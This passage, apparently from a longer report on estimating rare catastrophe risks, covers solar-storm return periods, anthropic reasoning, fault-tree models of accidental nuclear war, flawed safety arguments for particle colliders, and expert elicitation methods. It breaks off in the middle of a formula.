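With extreme value theory, analysts don't have to choose the curve in advance, because for most common distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an event already over the threshold exceeds it by more than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat, like that of a power law. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, events have a maximum size.

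Only the few events above the threshold can then be used to estimate ξ, and small errors in the estimate matter a great deal. The chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by at least ten times σ is about 1 in 240 if ξ is 0.2, about 1 in 22,000 if ξ is 0, and zero if ξ is −0.1. A few dozen large events are often too few to distinguish between these values.

### How often does a great solar storm come?

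Severe solar storms combine all these problems. The Sun sometimes throws out huge clouds of magnetised gas. If one reaches Earth with its magnetic field pointing south, it can set off a geomagnetic storm, in which rapid changes in Earth's magnetic field drive currents through power lines, pipelines and railways. The standard benchmark for such storms is the Carrington event of September 1859.

Scientists measure the strength of a geomagnetic storm by how far it lowers the magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). The continuous record of this index, known as Dst, goes back only to 1957. The largest storm in that record, in March 1989, reached 589 nT and blacked out Quebec. Researchers have only a handful of old measurements of the 1859 storm, and their estimates of its strength range from about 850 to 1,760 nT.

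The strength assigned to the Carrington event can alone change the estimated frequency of such storms several times over. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, used 1,760 nT and found that such a storm comes about once in 500 years. More recent work mostly puts the event at around 850 or 900 nT, which implies that a repeat is more likely.

The choice of curve matters about as much. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated the chance of another storm on the Carrington scale within ten years at 10.3% using a power law and 3.0% using a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail. The 95% intervals, 0.9–18.7% and 0.6–9.0%, overlap for much of their range. Riley and Love also warned that both figures may be too high if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

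David Roodman, a researcher for the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought the power law fitted the storms badly. In 2015 he used extreme value theory instead and estimated the probability at 0.33% a decade, with an interval from 0 to 4.0%. The most popular estimate at the time, by Peter Riley, was 12% a decade, about 36 times as high.

Roodman then began to doubt his own margin of error. Many standard formulas for uncertainty only work once there is enough data for averages to follow a bell curve, and a record with few big storms may have far too little. *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (Roodman 2017) describes how he tested the formulas on millions of artificial data sets for which he knew the right answer. Most of the formulas produced 95% intervals that contained the right answer only 85–90% of the time. The oldest method he tried, from 1938, came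 close to 95%. Another correction raised his central estimate to 0.70% a decade, and the 1938 method widened his interval to 0–11.6%, just short of Riley's estimate of 12%.

A longer record should help more than a better formula. Chapman, Horne and Watkins (2020), in *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles*, used aa, a cruder index that observatories have kept since 1868. Its individual readings are too coarse at the top of the scale to rank the largest storms. But the average of each year's highest 0.5% of readings tracks that year's worst Dst value, so they used the decades covered by both records to estimate the worst storm of each earlier year. Of the 150 years, 4% had at least one storm above 500 nT. They put the chance of a Carrington-class storm at 0.7% a year, about ten times Roodman's estimate of 0.70% per decade.

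Chapman and colleagues also tested whether the Carrington event belongs with the smaller storms since 1868. An estimate of about 850 nT puts it on the same curve as those storms. An estimate above about 1,000 nT would put it in a separate class that needs special conditions on the Sun and at Earth, and the smaller storms would be a poor guide to its frequency. Extrapolating from small events always assumes that the same process produces the large ones, which is very hard to check with only one or two large events.

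A short record is weak evidence for an upper limit, and some statistical estimates of one are hard to reconcile with the physics. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) applied extreme value theory to 58 years of storms (1957–2014), none above 589 nT, and estimated a maximum possible storm of about 851 nT. Calculations based on the physical forces involved give limits of about 2,000 to 2,500 nT, according to the review *Extreme solar events* (2022).

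Old archives can still change the count of extreme storms. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) reconstructs that storm from magnetic records and aurora sightings, including 13 from within 20 degrees of the magnetic equator. By a conservative estimate, the storm reached at least 834 nT, making it one of the three largest ever observed, along with those of 1859 and 1921. Counting from just after 1859, there have been two such storms in about 166 years, or 1.2% a year. The same Poisson method as before gives an interval from 0.15% to 4.4%.

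Converted to the five-year period of the British register, the main estimates fall on both sides of its boundaries.

| Estimate for a Carrington-size storm | As published | Over five years | Register score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% a decade | 5.3% | 4 |
| Chapman and colleagues | 0.7% a year | 3.5% | 3 |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% a decade | 1.5% | 3 |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | once in about 500 years | 1.0% | 2 or 3 |
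| Roodman | 0.70% a decade | 0.35% | 2 |

The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) reports that the government's 2025 rating was 5–25%. That range is at or above the top of these estimates, although the simple count that includes 1872 gives 5.8%, just inside it. The rating fits a storm above 500 nT much better, since a 4% annual chance comes to about 18% over five years. As with pandemics, the likelihood may be for a milder event than the scenario listed beside it.

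### Planning without an agreed return period

Officials began assessing space weather while this argument was still going on. In April 2010 ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace, and the British government asked which other natural hazards it had failed to assess. Space weather was an obvious one. That autumn a group of independent scientists began to write reasonable worst-case scenarios for it. *Development of space weather reasonable worst-case scenarios* (Hapgood, Angling and colleagues, 2021) explains how they chose the numbers.

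They usually used a once-in-a-century event as their benchmark, because governments commonly plan for that level, but considered rarer events where the result could be catastrophic, as at a nuclear power station. They wrote a separate scenario for each kind of infrastructure, based on the physical quantity that damages it. For the power grid, that quantity is how fast the magnetic field changes, rather than Dst. In 1989 the worst disturbance in Britain came about four hours before Dst reached its extreme, so a planner who watched only Dst would have looked at the wrong moment.

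The fastest recorded change in the magnetic field in Britain is 1,100 nT a minute, in 1989. The fastest in Europe over about the past 40 years was 2,700, in Sweden in 1982. Extreme value studies suggest that the largest change in a century would be several thousand. Hapgood and colleagues took the top of the 95% confidence interval, 4,000–5,000 nT a minute, as the worst case. This is a sensible way to handle a short record, because poor data widen the interval and make the plan more cautious. But anyone who reads the scenario as the expected storm of the century will overestimate the danger.

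Engineers could then estimate the damage. A change of 5,000 nT a minute might put about 13 large transformers out of service for weeks or months and cut off around two of the more than 600 connection points on Britain's grid. This would be a severe emergency in a few places, but far from a national collapse.

For solar radio bursts, the group set the worst case at two million standard units, because the strongest burst on record, in December 2006, exceeded one million. Direct measurements of radiation storms, in which fast particles from the Sun strike satellites and aircraft, cover only about 80 years. But the particles also create rare isotopes in the atmosphere, which end up in tree rings and polar ice and provide a much longer record. These isotopes show that a storm in the year 774 was about 30 times as strong as the largest one measured by instruments, in February 1956. By interpolating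 between the modern and ancient storms, the group estimated that a storm 2.4 times as strong as the one in 1956 comes about once a century.

The 1859 Carrington storm barely shows up in this natural archive. The flare was near the middle of the Sun's disc, which is a good position for sending a magnetic storm towards Earth but a poor one for sending particles. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) found that only ten of the 31 largest magnetic storms since 1957 came within five days of a severe particle storm. The 1859 storm may therefore have been unremarkable for radiation, and "Carrington-size" is meaningful only when the writer specifies what is being measured.

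Solar flares are a third measure, with their own return periods. Elvidge and Angling (2016) estimated in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares* that a flare like Carrington's comes about once in 100 years, or once in 30 years in the worst case. *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (2018) gives a return period of 110 years for a flare of class X45, on a scale of X-ray brightness. The confidence interval for the size of a 110-year flare runs from X31 to X108.

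Hapgood and colleagues advise officials to treat the scenarios as a set, because a single burst of solar activity can cause many of these effects within days. A grid operator, an airline and a satellite company may all face their worst disruption in the same week. The Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather* therefore describes one event, about the size of the Carrington event, lasting one to two weeks.

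The scientists have revised the scenarios several times as evidence came in, most recently in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026), published by STFC, a British research council. The largest gap in knowledge may now be the impacts of severe space weather rather than its likelihood. The National Audit Office found that the government still did not have a good understanding of the full range of impacts, or of how one failure would lead to another. We can learn little about either from what the 1859 storm did to telegraph systems.

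### Can survivors trust their own history?

Anyone who looks back at disasters that could have ended humanity, or stopped it from evolving, must belong to a species that survived. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate how likely such disasters are. Records of solar storms avoid this problem because the storms do not kill the people who record them.

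Suppose there are 1,000 planets on which intelligent life could evolve. Half of them suffer a giant impact, and nine in ten of those impacts prevent intelligent life from evolving. That leaves 500 planets that were never hit and 50 where intelligent life evolved despite an impact. If scientists on those 550 planets study their own planet's past, only 9% will find an impact, although 50% of the original 1,000 planets were hit.

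In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is not a bias. The disagreement is largely about whether one's own survival counts as evidence. Suppose a scientist does not know whether impacts hit half of all planets or only a tenth. The chance that a planet has no impact is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a clean record favours the safer possibility by 1.8 to 1. Now suppose she takes it for granted that her planet has observers, instead of counting that as evidence. If observers survive one impact in ten, 91% of planets with observers have a clean record in the first case and 99% in the second. The clean record then favours safety by only 1.09 to 1, and this weakening is the anthropic shadow.

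Critics say an analyst should not set aside the fact that we exist, because we are more likely to exist if impacts are rare. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. She could not have observed anything else, but she would still be right to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. The opposing view is that our survival cannot serve as a test, because nobody could have observed the other result. That view looks weak in the firing squad case, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

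Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set upper limits on the annual chance of natural extinction without settling the question. They used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), the same formula that gives the rule of three. For the chance of lasting 200,000 years to be at least 10%, μ has to be below 1 in 87,000. For it to be at least one in a million, a far more cautious test, μ has to be below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000.

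They then assumed that only species that develop science can ask the question, which is the assumption that gives the shadow the most effect. The limits hardly changed. If science develops by chance and can do so at any time, the 1 in 14,000 limit loosens by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the process usually is. This is because the few species that develop science in a very dangerous world are the ones that do it quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, survivors would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than the 200,000 that humans look back on.

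The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then find a long history, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, noting that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This is reasonable evidence that the timetable was not fixed, although making art takes much less knowledge than dating fossils.

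Their other checks depend less on human survival. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of less than two per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Supereruptions are much more frequent. At the RAND assessment's rate of about one every 15,000 years, humans have lived through roughly 13 of them, so most evidently do not come close to killing everyone. But by the logic of the rule of three, 13 survivals are still consistent with up to a 21% chance of extinction from the next one.

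The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. It is still somewhat useful for natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year would have to explain how modern conditions raised it at least 14-fold. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no evidence that we are safe from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

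Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that these newer risks are much larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. But Kennedy's odds were a judgement about one crisis, and the one in 1,000 is an assumption.

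## Can a model of causes replace missing events?

Kennedy's odds were a single judgement about a whole war. An analyst can instead identify the steps that would have to come before the war. No nuclear war has ever started by accident, but false alarms are common, and nuclear powers have faced each other in several crises. If the analyst can estimate how often each step leads to the next, they can combine those estimates into a probability for an event that has never happened.

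Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. They developed it in the 1970s for nuclear power stations, where meltdowns are too rare to count but pumps and valves fail often enough to measure, and later applied it to the Space Shuttle. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer and cryptographer, wanted scientific bodies to estimate the failure rate of nuclear deterrence too. A book from Johns Hopkins APL, an American defence research laboratory, credits his proposal with leading to a study that Congress ordered. The National Academies published the first part of that study as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

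### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the final event and works backwards to its causes. If several causes must all occur, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, adds them.

An event tree instead works forward from a first event, such as an alarm, and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of that outcome given everything earlier on the path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events, and adding up the paths with the same ending gives the probability of that ending. Analysts often use both kinds of tree, with a fault tree for how a warning system might fail and an event tree for what people might do next.

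This small example uses invented numbers. The final event is a country launching nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The country watches for missiles with satellites and radar, and four things all have to go wrong for a mistaken launch to happen.

| Step | Illustrative value | Where a real value might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites give a false alarm | 100 a year | Logs of the warning centre |
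| Radar also shows missiles by mistake | 1 in 10,000 | Radar logs and tests |
| Officers fail to spot the error in time | 1 in 10 | Exercises |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 10 | Expert judgement |

Multiplying the four values gives 1 in 10,000 a year.

The analyst then tests which step matters most. Doubling the estimate for any of the four steps doubles the answer, so the most important step is the one with the widest range of plausible values. With good logs, the analyst might know the number of satellite alarms to within a few per cent. The chance that the leader launches could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that range alone makes the answer vary from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000.

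The radar figure has a less obvious weakness. It is correct only if the radar and the satellites fail independently. But one cause can mislead both systems, such as a harmless rocket that looks like a missile, or a training tape loaded into the computer that receives both signals. Suppose that one satellite alarm in 100 has such a cause. The radar will then confirm about 1 false alarm in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the risk of war will rise to about 1% a year. Over a century, this raises the chance of war from 1% to 63%.

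A crisis can undermine several steps at once. Commanders who already expect an attack may accept a warning from satellites without radar confirmation. With about two satellite alarms a week and the last two steps unchanged, a three-week crisis would carry a 6% chance of war. One such crisis every 50 years would add about 0.1 percentage points to the average annual risk. That is ten times the original estimate, even though crises take up only about a thousandth of the time. Frightened officers and leaders would probably also make worse decisions, which would raise the figure further.

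The National Academies list independence among the simplifying assumptions that may be inappropriate. To avoid assuming it, analysts can estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. For example, an engineer would estimate how often the radar errs when the satellites have already erred, which is harder to measure than how often it errs overall. People who build fault trees also leave out causes they can't recall or imagine, so their totals tend to be too low.

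### What the nuclear models found

Hellman's own model, from 2008, covers a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out its four steps. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that might have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no data on how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that use leads to full-scale war, so he used a range of 10–50% for each. Multiplying the four steps together gives a probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. All of that 25-fold range comes from the two steps that have never happened, and it would be wider if he had allowed for the uncertainty in a count of only three events.

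*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds a more detailed tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The American procedure for checking a warning has three stages. A signal from one type of sensor prompts a Missile Display Conference, where operators check the data. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If the warning still looks convincing, a Missile Attack Conference follows, which includes a briefing for the president.

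From 1977 to 1983 the Americans held 999 conferences at the first stage and six at the second, and they are not known to have reached the third. The nearest thing to a third-stage alert came in 1995, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from a submarine. Russia did not launch. For steps with no recorded failures, Barrett and colleagues used the same starting assumption as Laplace's rule. After one alert and no launch, that rule gives a one in three chance that a leader would launch next time, a figure that reflects the shortage of data much more than how leaders behave. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is perhaps the most obvious weakness of their approach.

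They gave each uncertain step a range of values, drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the risk for each. The median was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%. The largest sources of uncertainty included how long leaders have to decide, how many second-stage alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch.

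Such a wide range is hard to check against history. Barrett and colleagues assumed the warning systems had worked in much the same way since 1975. By the rule of three, 37 years without an accidental war rule out only an annual chance above about 8%, so nearly all of their range is consistent with that record. Their median is close to Hellman's overall estimate of roughly 1% a year, but this is weak support because Hellman's figure covers every route to war between the two countries, not just false alarms, and they took their estimate of how often crises happen partly from him.

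The inputs are another weakness. The alarm counts were already three decades old in 2013, because the American command had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russia's system works much like the American one. They modeled crises separately but otherwise treated most uncertain inputs as unrelated.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one country did so, the median risk would fall to 0.5%. The true risk might be ten times higher or lower than the model's estimate, but keeping the submarines away could still cut it by about the same proportion, as long as the estimates with and without the policy are off by a similar factor. The National Academies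 likewise conclude that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones.

Baum and colleagues tried to include every route to nuclear war and found 14. In six of them, a country knowingly strikes first, after a crisis, a war of its own or a war between smaller states it supports. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. They gave no probability for any of these, because the numbers would need "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong. This limit is sensible because international tension makes threats and false alarms more frequent and leaders more likely to act on them. An analyst who estimated 14 separate risks and added them up would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake of assuming independence. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, from Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says the institute's general policy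 is to quantify a risk only when there is a rigorous enough basis, and lists similar trees for artificial superintelligence.

American officials seem to use these methods more for nuclear terrorism than for nuclear war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) lists the methods that agencies described to the committee. For nuclear war, these were mostly assessments based on intelligence, war games and tabletop exercises. For terrorism, they included probabilistic risk assessment, used by the Department of Homeland Security among others. The lists are not exhaustive, but the difference makes sense, since a terrorist group has to steal or make nuclear material, build a device and move it, and analysts can study many of those steps separately.

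### What does a near miss show?

Near misses, events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, supply much of the data for these models. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, examines cases in which nuclear weapons came close to being used. According to the University of Bristol's summary, *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*, a technical fault or a breakdown in communication nearly set off a large launch in several of the 13 cases. Individuals prevented these launches by betting that the alarm was a glitch, and some had to go against procedure to do so.

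Others read the same history as reassuring. As Baum and colleagues report, Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis. On this view, an officer who dismisses a false alarm is one of the safeguards, and the near misses show that the safeguards work. This is persuasive where checking alarms was the officer's job, but much less so where the officer had to break the rules, because the next officer might follow them.

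Accounts of an incident can differ on even the basic facts. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. An analyst might put the chance of a launch at one in three if the first version is right and one in 1,000 if the second is. Baum and colleagues collected about 60 incidents, probably the largest such list at the time, but did not try to rate how close each came to war.

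The number of near misses, by itself, has little effect on the estimated risk of war. Suppose there have been k near misses in n years, and none led to war. They happen at a rate of k/n a year, and by Laplace's rule the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/(k + 2). The annual risk is the product of the two. Over 72 years, 13 near misses give a risk of 1.2% a year, and 60 give 1.3%. Each extra near miss raises the estimated rate of near misses but lowers the estimated chance that the next one leads to war, and the two effects almost cancel out.

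The risk depends on how dangerous each incident was, and the lack of a war is weak evidence about that too. If each of 13 near misses had a one in ten chance of leading to war, the world would still have had a 25% chance of escaping them all, compared with 99% if each had a one in 1,000 chance. The peaceful outcome is therefore only about four times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

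The political scientist Andrew Bennett also points out that the known cases will remain a biased and incomplete sample because so much of the evidence is classified. Governments may also have fixed the fault behind an old incident, or only the part they noticed. Near misses are most reliable as evidence of what can happen. Analysts know to include training tapes, faulty computer chips and weather in a fault tree because all three have caused false alarms.

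### When the calculation itself is wrong

A forgotten branch is one example of a more general problem. Any calculated probability depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. This matters most when the calculated risk is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

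P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies this figure, but a minister needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The case where the argument is right then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

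The result depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if the argument were wrong, which is usually the number we know least about. The table varies this number and keeps the other two the same.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

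Britain's 2019 risk assessment used a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, which would exclude the first three of these risks but not the fourth. So whether a danger is assessed or ignored could depend on a guess that appears nowhere in the report.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are imperfect guides to the reliability of a major safety review. Such a review gets far more checking than an ordinary paper, and most of the errors in the sample were small, but a review may also depend on dozens of steps.

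Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. The model may leave something out. Or the underlying theory may be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was 20–40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

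Causal models of nuclear weapons have both succeeded and failed. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, checked whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They correctly concluded that known physics made this very unlikely. In March 1954, designers at Los Alamos, the project's main weapons laboratory, expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the designers, expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high, had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

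If a risk is estimated at 50%, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. For the same reason, the formula changes larger estimates much less. If Barrett and colleagues' figure of 0.9% a year had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the true risk in that case were 5%, the overall risk would be 1.3%.

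Another objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The formula therefore only matters where somebody can describe a way for the harm to happen.

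### The particle colliders

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until nothing was left of Earth. The laboratory could avoid any such danger by not switching the machine on.

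The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying it. But debris from such a strike moves fast, whereas head-on collisions between two beams can leave slow debris, which is more likely to react with its surroundings. In 1999 a group of physicists therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strange matter from those collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, and from that rate the group put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

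Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. An error would not necessarily mean a disaster, but 0.3% is more than a million times the calculated risk of two in a billion, so that calculation can't be taken at face value.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. It relied partly on Earth's own survival, and so ignored the selection effect behind the "anthropic shadow". They corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss serious gaps even in important safety reviews. But the corrected limit was about 2,000 times lower than the original, so a flawed argument for safety can still reach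 the right conclusion.

The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, could make a microscopic black hole that would swallow Earth. Physicists had mostly assumed that such a black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. Some had suggested using the collider to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics reasonably asked why everyone's safety should depend on an unobserved process.

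In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. First, several different theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, a black hole that did not decay would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would make charged black holes too, and Earth would have captured them long ago, yet it has survived. Third, a stable black hole with no charge would either take longer to consume Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers can see that these very dense stars have lived for a long time.

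This design is much stronger than one long chain, in which every step has to be right. If each of the three arguments had a one in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But as with the satellites and radar, the arguments could share an error. A one in 10,000 chance of a misunderstanding about gravity that defeated all three would make total failure about 100 times more likely.

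Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of destroying Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million to stay within that limit. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

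That is the weakest part of their case. A mistake in the third argument, for example, would not affect the other two, and nobody has good evidence that dangerous black holes can exist. A figure well below 0.15% therefore seems quite defensible, although it would be a judgement rather than a calculation. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They wanted other groups to repeat the calculations independently, a "red team" to try to show that the danger was real, and a "blue team" to assess it objectively.

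*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. For deciding whether to run the collider, such a figure is no more reassuring than one in a trillion, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is much larger than either.

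The case for the Large Hadron Collider's safety still rests almost entirely on physics. The collider began high-energy collisions in 2010, and by the rule of three, 16 years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above roughly 20%. Even that calculation does not account for the fact that nobody would be left to record a failure.

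## How far can expert judgement and forecasting be trusted?

Most fault trees contain at least one number that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a leader would order a launch after a convincing false alarm, so an expert has to estimate it. People who answer without preparation tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and in a meeting the most senior person can shift everyone else's answers towards their own. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' knowledge into probabilities or ranges, and most of its steps exist to limit these two problems.

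### From opinions to a number

The organisers first choose the experts. For the launch question, they might want engineers who know the warning systems, historians of past crises and former officers. Variety matters because averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones.

People who collect forecasts from experts write questions that everyone will read in the same way. "Is nuclear war likely?" is too vague, because experts may differ about the period, what counts as a war and what counts as likely. A better question is "What is the chance that a nuclear weapon kills anyone in war before 1 January 2031?", because anyone can check later whether that happened.

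Each expert answers privately. If the answer is a quantity, such as a number of deaths, the organisers usually ask for low and high values before a best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The low and high values are often the 5th and 95th percentiles, meaning that the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high value.

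A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names and asks why they differ. Sometimes two experts have read the question differently, or one knows of a study the others have missed. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these into one answer.

The way experts' estimates are combined matters a great deal when the probabilities are small. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. The average is 4.4% and the median is 0.5%. Nearly all of the average comes from the expert who said 20%, but the median would be the same if that expert had said 2% or 90%. Which figure is better depends on whether that expert knows something the others don't, which can't be worked out from the estimates alone.

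Four well-known protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in who produces the final figure.

| Protocol | How experts exchange views | Where the final figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | A summary of the last round, often the median |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates |
| Sheffield | A workshop after private estimates | One distribution that the group agrees on |
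| Cooke's classical model | Often very little | An average weighted by scores on test questions |

RAND researchers developed Delphi in the 1950s. Its anonymity protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones, but participants see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and some will move towards the middle without having learned anything. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), facilitators do not seek agreement, so a lone dissenter can keep her estimate. Sheffield facilitators ask the group to agree on what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This gives a decision maker a single distribution and the reasons for it, although a forceful speaker can still shape the result. Organisers can also combine the protocols, for example by adding test questions to an IDEA panel and using Cooke's weights.

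### Testing the experts

Most elicitations give every expert's answers equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, thought organisers should find out which experts were good at making such judgements. In his classical model, experts answer the real questions along with ten or more test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

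For each test question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, the truth should fall into the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares in which the truths actually fell. The mismatch is:

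I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

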